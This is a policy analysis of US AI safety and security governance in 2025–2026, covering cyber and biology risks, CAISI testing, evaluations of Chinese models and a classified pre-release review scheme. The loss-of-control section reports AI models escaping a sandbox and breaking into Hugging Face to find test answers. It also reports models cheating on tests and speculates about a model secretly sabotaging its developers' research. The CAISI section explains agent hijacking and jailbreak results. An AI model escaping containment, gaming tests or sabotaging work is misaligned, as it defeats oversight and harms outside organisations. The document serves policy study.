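Events in July 2026 filled part of that gap. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, in an attack that Mondaq's legal analysis *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) puts at roughly 17,000 actions in under two days. Hugging Face detected the attack. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Two of the three had not detected anything, so some real networks are evidently no better guarded than the simulated one.

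There is also evidence of human enemies, a threat that exists whether or not AI safety is framed as a security matter. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that state-backed hackers had tried to break into US government systems with Claude's help (Porcaro 2026, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*).

### Biological weapons

The most direct evidence on biology is less alarming. Biden's 2023 definition covered models that make it much easier for non-experts to create such weapons, and a randomized trial published in February 2026 tested something close to this. Researchers divided 153 novices into two groups, one with access to mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the other with the internet alone. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together stand in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

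The primary outcome was how many people completed the core of that process. Four people in the AI group did (about 5 per cent), compared with five in the other group (nearly 7 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

This null result does not rule out a large benefit from AI, because so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI hindering novices slightly or helping them a lot. The trial also did not test trained biologists, who would start with the laboratory skills that most of these novices lacked.

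The models also date from mid-2025, long before Mythos, and cyber capabilities improved a great deal in between. Biological capabilities may well have improved too, but the gain in hacking is not a reliable measure of the gain in biology. A model can practise hacking entirely on computers, whereas a novice following a model's instructions still has to keep cells alive in a dish.

That difference also affects what governments know. Testers can rerun a simulated network attack on every new model within days. A laboratory trial needs volunteers and takes months, and companies have replaced the models by the time the results come out. Officials who act only on demonstrated risks will therefore tend to act on the ones that are quickest to demonstrate, which may not be the worst, since a pandemic could kill far more people than almost any cyberattack.

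Biden's officials had planned for some of these difficulties. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) describes a planned roadmap for classified biological evaluations, which was to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on an offensive weapon. Tests on a simulated office network rarely raise that problem. The memorandum also called for better tools to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Screening works even if nobody knows how much a particular model helps an attacker, because the attacker still needs the materials.

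### Loss of control

Loss of control over an AI system is hard to frame as a security threat because it can happen without anyone intending it. Governments know how to deter foreign states and prosecute hackers, but neither method works on an AI model.

The Hugging Face breach began as a security test, meant to show how well several OpenAI models could exploit flawed software. OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards and ran them in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to keep a program away from outside systems, but a piece of third-party software still connected it to the outside. According to Mondaq's analysis, the models found a flaw in that software and reached the internet on 9 July, a date also given in the Congressional Research Service's briefing on the shift from safety to security. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Porcaro, citing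 Reuters, writes that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that observers called the incident the first real-world case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about. Others dislike that description, and Mondaq's *OpenAI And "Escaping" Models*, a commentary on English law, objects even to the word "escaped". On this view, the models were solving a puzzle without malice, and the people who set it failed to foresee one route to the solution. That may well be right, but it is a weak objection, because a large part of what those researchers worried about was a capable system reaching its goal by a harmful route its makers did not foresee.

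The incident fits Biden's 2023 definition only loosely, since he had described models that evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", and a model can break out of a sandbox without deceiving anyone. The Accord of September 2026 fits the incident more closely. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, its signatories undertake to monitor their models' "alignment", or how far the models behave as people intend, and to ensure that the models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Within three months, safety in the sense that the Congressional Research Service had seen fading was thus partly back, mostly as a promise to prevent hacking.

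One advantage of treating these events as cyber incidents is that companies and police already know how to respond to network break-ins. Hugging Face could shut the intruder out without first explaining its behavior. Better network security also protects against both foreign hackers and stray AI agents.

The law fits less well when an AI model breaks into a computer without a person directing it. Executive Order 14409 calls for prosecuting anyone "who utilizes AI" to break into a computer, which suggests a person acting with a purpose. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes intentional or knowing acts. Mondaq's American analysis cites a provision on reckless damage, under which a company might be liable if it switched off safeguards while leaving a model connected to the outside world. But that provision still requires someone to have entered the computer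 intentionally, and a prosecutor would have to identify that person. English law has the same gap because it refers to a "person" gaining unauthorised access.

A record of unauthorised access also leaves out why it happened. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI got into other people's systems. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake left some of the test environments connected. OpenAI's models had to get through a barrier to reach the internet. Anthropic therefore needed to configure its tests properly, while OpenAI could patch the flaw in its sandbox and still have models that would look for another one.

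Training probably explains that tendency. Developers reward a model for completing tasks, and it may learn to complete them in ways nobody wanted, a problem that a firewall does not address. Gold (2026) reports in *What went wrong* that every frontier model in a recent set of tests by the UK AI Security Institute tried to cheat at least some of the time. She also quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, as saying that models consider the consequences of their actions only if their developers train them to.

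Cyber rules also tend to miss what happens before a model is released. One of the OpenAI models in the July breach had never been available to the public. Under Executive Order 14409, companies may give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before it goes to other trusted partners. Federal testers could use that time to learn how good the model is at hacking, but its developer may already have been running it internally for months. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

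Some of the most worrying internal failures would involve no break-in. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes a hypothetical model that has legitimate access to a company's research code and quietly falsifies results or steers its developers towards dead ends. This is speculative, and nobody has shown a model doing it on a serious scale. But companies increasingly use models to write the code for their successors, and a security team looking for intruders would have little reason to notice this kind of sabotage.

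Gold points out that biologists study dangerous viruses under strict rules against leaks, while no comparable rules govern AI agents. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told her that companies might have to fly engineers to a data center to run the riskiest tests, instead of relying on cloud systems, and should be able to cut off a model's network access by hand. The government's interest in testing makes such rules more urgent, because measuring a model's full strength requires running it with reduced safeguards, and more tests mean more chances for an accident like the one in July.

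Porcaro thinks the national-security debate has passed over the more basic question of who should pay for the damage. He wants courts to treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, as American law already treats blasting with explosives. A company that uses explosives must generally pay for the damage they cause, even if it took every reasonable care. Porcaro favors this rule for AI because nobody can completely eliminate the risk to digital infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove what a model's developer knew or intended, and developers would have a financial reason to contain their models. The Accord has no similar rule. According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, companies don't have to publish their audit results either.

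### Risk thresholds for military AI

Which risks count matters in another way when the government itself uses AI. Khlaaf and Myers West focus on military AI and blame talk of an arms race for lowering its safety standards. In ordinary engineering, a society first settles on a threshold for acceptable risk, as Starr proposed for nuclear power. Engineers then assemble a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a particular system meets that threshold in a particular setting.

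Safety standards can set strict limits on failure. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a standard four-level scale for safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown. At the lowest level, the function may fail between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the times it is needed. At the highest, it may fail no more than 1 in 10,000 times.

Nobody has set such a threshold for general-purpose AI models. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies and safety organisations have instead changed what safety terms mean. "Safety" comes to mean that a model has the right goals or lacks certain dangerous abilities, and a "safety case" can support a vague claim, such as that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe". General tests of ability then replace tests of a system in its actual use. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements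 and have no test for vehicles in general. A model that does well on puzzles may still be bad at choosing targets, and the supposed need to beat China discourages people from taking the time to test this.

Their main American example is the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate these models for defence. It ended with the creation of a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", and little was public about that unit's testing methods. They also describe an Israeli algorithm that used mobile-phone data to estimate how many civilians were in an area of Gaza, but did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones.

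These examples show armed forces using AI with weak testing, but they don't quite show that a security framing lowered the standard. Showing that would require a case in which officials relaxed an existing threshold, or in which a similar civilian system had to meet a stricter one. Khlaaf and Myers West, writing in 2025, also treated fears about models acting on their own as largely speculative, a view that was easier to hold before July 2026. Their central complaint holds despite both points. NSPM-11, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, requires the government's AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". These are good requirements, but they don't specify how often a system may fail.

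Defenders of the security framing reply that governments have few people who can test frontier models and should assign those people to the gravest harms. British ministers made roughly this argument when they removed bias from their institute's remit and said that other programmes were dealing with it. The same division of labour makes some sense in the United States, because civil-rights and consumer agencies can act against biased hiring software under existing law, while hardly anyone outside the government has the clearances to judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is accurate.

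The shortage is real, too. According to the Congressional Research Service, Executive Order 14409 relies on money that agencies already have, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any in its 2027 budget for the clearinghouse that the order requires it to set up. But Congress could respond to a shortage by funding more testers. The government also left biological weapons out of its main order on frontier models, which it would hardly have done if it were ranking harms by gravity. The reply also doesn't address the point about military systems. The scientists who test whether a model can help an attacker mostly don't decide whether the Pentagon's own software is fit to use, so concentrating on the gravest harms is no reason to hold that software to a lower standard.

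## Testing by a civilian institute

According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, many people think the Commerce Department's testing center has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. But no law requires companies to let the center test their models, or officials to act on the results.

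### How a test works

Testing requires an agreement, which the developer is free to refuse. In NSM-25, Biden told AISI to test at least two frontier models before their release, but only "subject to private sector cooperation", in the words of *White House Issues Memorandum*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick. OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed agreements with AISI in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the center has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 the center signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

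The agreements let the testers study a model before and after its release. By May 2026 they had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often provide a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), the testers learn little about whether it could write one for someone who got past the refusal.

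Some safeguards may remain even when testers turn others off. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a Chinese model with three American models, which the testers ran without their "system-level" safeguards, such as separate filters for dangerous topics. The American models still had the refusals that their developers had trained into them. Someone who stole the weights could remove those too, so the scores may understate what a stolen model could do.

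Besides the security risks on Biden's list, AISI had to find ways to measure general ability in science, mathematics, coding and reasoning where it was likely to matter for national security. Testers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark, ExploitBench, covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can. It scores points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of its choice. Mythos Preview earned 57 per cent of the available points, GPT-5.5 41 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 38 per cent.

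Benchmarks work less well for agents. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests would check only whether it had booked the right flight, he says, and would miss a huge mistake it made along the way.

After the tests, the developer gets feedback and can choose to improve the model. The public learns much less. NIST's announcement of the May agreements doesn't name any of the 40 or so models. Transformer found that the safety documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or it may have reported them privately.

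### TRAINS and the nuclear tests

A civilian tester may not be able to tell whether a model's detailed answer about a weapon is right. In November 2024 AISI therefore set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Its members come from the Pentagon (including the NSA), the Energy Department and its laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, according to Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* (2024) and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. MeriTalk reports that they cover nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

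AISI chaired the group, so a measurement agency was coordinating the work of military and intelligence agencies. NSM-25 strengthened AISI's position by requiring every agency that ran or paid for safety tests of AI systems to send it the results within 30 days, according to JD Supra's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI*. NSPM-11, which replaced that memorandum in June 2026, has a section on AI threats that mentions security officials but not CAISI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

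Nuclear risk was an exception to AISI's lead from the start. Under NSM-25, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear warheads, was to lead government-wide testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. This included red teaming, in which testers play the part of an attacker. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) adds that the department would help coordinate assessments of chemical and biological threats and supply testing facilities. CAISI's later agreements with developers also allow tests in classified environments, with evaluators from other agencies taking part.

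### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's best-known published work is on Chinese models. It can test many of them without an agreement with the developer, because anyone can download their weights. The AI Action Plan required these tests, and on 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek. That January, the Chinese company had surprised the technology industry with R1, a capable model trained at low cost.

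The testers compared DeepSeek's R1, an update called R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, a mix of public ones and private ones that CAISI had built with academic institutions and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks.

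How far V3.1 trailed depends on the American model and the task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. CAISI published these figures in December 2025 with its evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
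| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

V3.1 was far behind GPT-5 at hacking and about level with it on general knowledge. It beat gpt-oss, the only open-weight American model in the comparison, on everything in the table except hacking. The comparison with gpt-oss may be more useful to a company that wants to run a model on its own computers.

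The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarize her email, and one message might tell the agent to send her password to a stranger. A secure agent ignores that instruction and finishes the summary. CAISI had earlier tested for hijacking with ETH Zurich researchers' AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces, travel sites, chat channels and bank accounts in which an agent has tools it can misuse. In the 2025 evaluation, agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents running on frontier American models. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login details, all inside the simulation. NIST's announcement doesn't give the two rates, so the ratio could come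 from a very low American rate or a high Chinese one.

With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. This difference matters more to a business that offers the model to customers than to someone with the weights, who can remove the model's refusals altogether and then needs no jailbreak.

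CAISI also found that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35 per cent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. On politically sensitive questions, it found that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

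### Objections to the evaluation

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He has a stake in the argument because he makes "uncensored" open models, but several of his objections are specific enough to check. He complains that CAISI blurred the distinction between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to servers in China, and running the downloaded weights, which sends no data anywhere. He is right that only the app raises that problem, and that the evaluation found no spyware or backdoor in the weights. Hijacking is a danger in both cases, though, because a hijacked agent can give away its user's password wherever the model is running.

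He also asks why CAISI left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's models, since open models may have fewer safeguards than closed ones. He overlooks gpt-oss, an open American model that CAISI did test, but one such model is weak evidence for deciding whether DeepSeek's weaknesses come from being Chinese, from being open or from a small budget for safety training.

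Hartford's complaint about secret benchmarks is harder to settle. Outsiders can't reproduce a test without seeing it, but if the questions are public, a model may have been trained on them, and its score would then partly measure memorization. CAISI responded in later work by using both public and private tests and choosing them before seeing the results.

The political objection applies most strongly to how the Commerce Department presented the work. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was much more careful in its own disclaimer, which MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes. CAISI wrote that including a model did not "assert their superiority over any other model", and that its measurements had known limitations.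 The Action Plan had also chosen the questions, and Hartford points out that nobody asked CAISI to count how often American models repeat the American government's views. None of this makes the hijacking results wrong, but a reader who saw only Lutnick's statement would expect a one-sided report.

### Later evaluations of Chinese models

The later evaluations look less like advocacy, partly because some of their findings were awkward for Lutnick. The evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found that political censorship depended heavily on the language of the question. Its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English. An American business using the model in English would therefore see fairly little of the problem that had featured prominently two months earlier.

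In April 2026 CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. To get that number, the testers borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the probability that the model solves the task at

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored about 800 and GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. V4 Pro's score was close to that of GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

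A single ability score hides large differences between subjects. V4 Pro solved 96 or 97 per cent of the problems on each of the three mathematics benchmarks, within a few points of GPT-5.5. It solved an estimated 32 per cent of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-5.5. The hacking comparison matters much more to officials worried about cyberattacks than an eight-month average does.

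DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 Pro level with American models only about two months old. CAISI got a lower result mainly because it added tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including two whose questions were not public. One of those came from the ARC Prize Foundation, an outside organisation, so the result did not rest only on CAISI's own unpublished questions. The same evaluation found that V4 Pro cost less than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. In September 2025, higher cost had been one of NIST's main criticisms of DeepSeek.

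CAISI found an even smaller gap when it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched an American model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in cyber ability. The testers tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on it through emails, calendar entries and documents. None of them worked, so DeepSeek's weakness in 2025 was evidently not common to all Chinese models, though GLM-5.2 held up less well than closed American models when an automated system searched for new attacks.

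GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, in which models are told to produce working exploits and no harmful intent is stated. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. That comparison somewhat favours the American models, because CAISI tested them with the extra filters that ordinary customers get and tested GLM-5.2 without any. CAISI chose this set-up because downloaded copies of GLM-5.2 have no such filters, and it warned that Z.ai's own online service might give different results.

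### Money and leadership

The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press. Transformer put the 2026 figure at about $15 million because it included half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Britain's institute also has more than three times the staff. Like the center, it lacks regulatory powers, but Transformer found that it had more influence across government, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

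CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been an Anthropic researcher, and some officials blamed his removal on the administration's feud with that company, according to the Hindustan Times reprint. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. The head of NIST has been acting director since, and other staff have left. During the episode over Anthropic's newest models that summer, Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the models could do, and CAISI seems to have tested one of them only days before the model went offline. Transformer concluded that CAISI's tests had little influence on the decision.

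A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorize $100 million for the center. A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the center's existing duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that a House spending ceiling allowed. It would also commission a study of whether to move the center out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense Department, arguing that Commerce's job of promoting business can conflict with testing companies' products. Moving it to the Energy Department would bring it closer to supercomputers and people with clearances. Testing would effectively cease to be civilian if the center moved to the Defense Department.

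### The end of public reports

In June 2026 administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. They also had it take down the announcement of the May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Some officials saw these moves as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to control model testing, and complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI supported CAISI and asked that it get more resources.

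Secrecy is reasonable for some results. For example, a detailed account of how an unreleased model breaks into a browser could help attackers before anyone has fixed the flaw. But CAISI's published reports didn't contain such details. The GLM-5.2 assessment gives ExploitBench scores but no exploits, and the biology questions remain private.

In a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, Republican senator Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role but wanted CAISI to work alongside it and to publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's reports help researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. This national-security argument for openness is stronger than it may look, because most of the firms that might install a flawed model have nobody with a security clearance and so couldn't read classified findings.

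The halt may not have been complete at first. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July, a month after the order to stop, and gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press described the center as no longer publishing research.

Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, thinks testing should become more public as models improve. Taylor, who set up the center and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, contrasts the summer's break-ins by AI models with new mathematical results from an OpenAI system, whose proofs other people could check. He wants safety benchmarks that are just as open to checking. Proofs are unusually well suited to this because they remain valid after publication, whereas developers can train models to pass a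 published safety test.

### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October 2026, CNA cited a report by *The Information* that three senior officials from the center, by then called CAISSI, would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center. A White House official said poor coordination with Commerce had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

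Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, thinks the administration treats model safety as a security matter that needs "executive discretion and secrecy", at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Nobody has shown that the White House altered a test result, but the critics' fear is based on more than the reorganisation. The White House had already removed a director and stopped publication while the center still answered to Commerce.

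Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI's experience over the summer supports the point about prominence, since good tests matter little if the people making the decision don't use them. An adviser who works near Cairncross may do more to stop a dangerous release than a careful report from NIST. As of November, the extra money was still only a hope. Access also depends on staying in favour with the officials who grant it, so an adviser may hesitate to report that a model the president wants released is unsafe. Putting the center's duties and its right to publish into law would protect it better, and its staff could stay in the White House.

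## Classified testing before release

Officials halted CAISI's public reports while they built a second testing system, in which the results and much of the method are secret. The system comes from section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (2026), in the Federal Register, in which Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to produce a classified measure of how well AI models can hack and a voluntary arrangement for examining the most capable models before release.

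### The procedure in the order

The three agencies must first build a "classified benchmarking process" and decide how high a model must score to count as a covered frontier model. The Director of the NSA then decides which models qualify. The Director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but does not need their agreement. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so no outsider is entitled to see a score. The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

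Under the voluntary part, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so they can use it to make critical infrastructure more secure.

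The 30-day period is a maximum, and earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The order counts back from a model's release to trusted partners, so the public may wait much longer. News reports often describe the period instead as the month before public release.

Under the last clause of section 3, nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The scheme therefore gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). But the clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. The order also creates no right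 enforceable in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue under the order.

### One model's path

Suppose a company called Northfield has almost finished a model called N4. The dates below are guesses, except for the 30-day limit, which the order sets.

On day 1, Northfield's engineers find that N4 completes simulated attacks that their previous model failed to complete. They suspect that N4 is over the threshold but can't check, because they don't know what the threshold is. Northfield contacts the government, and the NSA runs its benchmark. On day 15, the Director finds that N4 is a covered frontier model.

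Government testers get access on day 16. Over the next few weeks they discover that N4 can break into a common brand of industrial controller, and they may or may not tell Northfield. Meanwhile, Northfield proposes six banks and a cloud company as partners, and officials want to add an electricity firm that Northfield has never dealt with. The order has no rule for settling a disagreement.

On day 46 the partners receive N4 and start looking for vulnerabilities in their own systems. Northfield releases the model to the public on day 90. Officials could have asked Northfield to wait longer, but they had no power under section 3 to require it.

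Going by the order's text, the people affected could know roughly this much at each stage:

| Stage | Northfield | Competitors | Outside researchers | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request (day 1) | Its own test results, but not the threshold | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless officials volunteer it |
| NSA's finding (day 15) | That N4 is covered, and its score if the NSA shares it | Nothing official | The score, if the NSA chooses to share it | What officials disclose in a classified briefing |
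| Government access (days 16–45) | Whatever findings officials pass on | Rumours | Nothing, unless officials consult them | The same |
| Trusted partners (days 46–89) | Who the partners are and what they report | Whatever partners are free to tell them | The same | The same, plus anything the partners tell members |
| Public release (day 90) | How customers use N4 | How N4 performs, by using it | How N4 performs, but not how that compares with the NSA's result | Public tests and Northfield's own documents |

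The order doesn't require officials to report to Congress at any stage. Members who got a classified briefing would learn more than the public, but they couldn't repeat it at an open hearing.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that the voluntary framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through the text the next day with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it. Axios reported in September (*Scoop*, 2026) that company staff had therefore been working largely from memory.

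It is unclear which companies have joined the arrangement. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House had announced no agreements. Both can be true if the companies agreed informally. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants, but the government has not published a list.

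Outsiders know of the contents only through unnamed people who attended. An earlier Axios *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as closed-source (the developer keeps the weights to itself), state-of-the-art and a risk to national security. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two terms. This definition is an odd fit with the order, under which a model qualifies by its score on a cyber test, whether or not its weights are public. One source told Axios in September that the government was in effect relying on companies to recognize when they had made a frontier model.

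The framework excludes open-weight models, but officials told the companies that they were considering including them (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). Chinese developers are a separate problem because the framework depends on companies wanting to be on good terms with the US government. A source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

Officials from several agencies will review the submitted models, keep them in high-security environments and log who uses them. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, which would be a notable restriction because most proposals for regulating AI overlook internal use. The word could also mean government employees. Even if Nolan is right, the restriction would come late, because officials asked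 for models as close to launch as possible.

The framework has no process for companies to publicly report harm caused by unreleased models, although the Hugging Face attack only weeks earlier had involved one. The European Union requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. When asked about this gap, the White House said it was still working with the industry to put the framework into practice.

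Officials had told companies in August that they would hold a public event to promote the framework, according to Semafor. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September, and it remained so on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest known case of the government reviewing a model after the framework was finished. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed the review shortly before the model's release and called it productive, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. Under its own safety rules, OpenAI had classed Astra as its first model with "critical" cyber capability, but it is not public whether the NSA designated Astra a covered frontier model. The length of the review is not public either.

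### How voluntary it is

Altman said OpenAI had not been required to submit Astra, "but we of course did it." OpenAI may have done so out of good citizenship or because it thought refusing would be unwise.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues for the second reading. Conner, who works on technology policy, takes his main evidence from the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news" and said that the government had requested it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, which took place the next day. Conner argues that a company that has just seen a competitor's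 products forced off the market will treat a government request as an order.

OpenAI clearly didn't want the delay, so the case shows that an informal request can hold back a major release. But the request came before the framework existed, and the delay lasted less than two weeks. Google also gave the government early access to a model that summer, 3.5 Flash Cyber, with no sign of a dispute. A better test would be a company openly refusing a review, which would show whether refusal had consequences. In July, the Congressional Research Service suggested only that Congress might consider how the action against Anthropic affects companies' willingness to comply.

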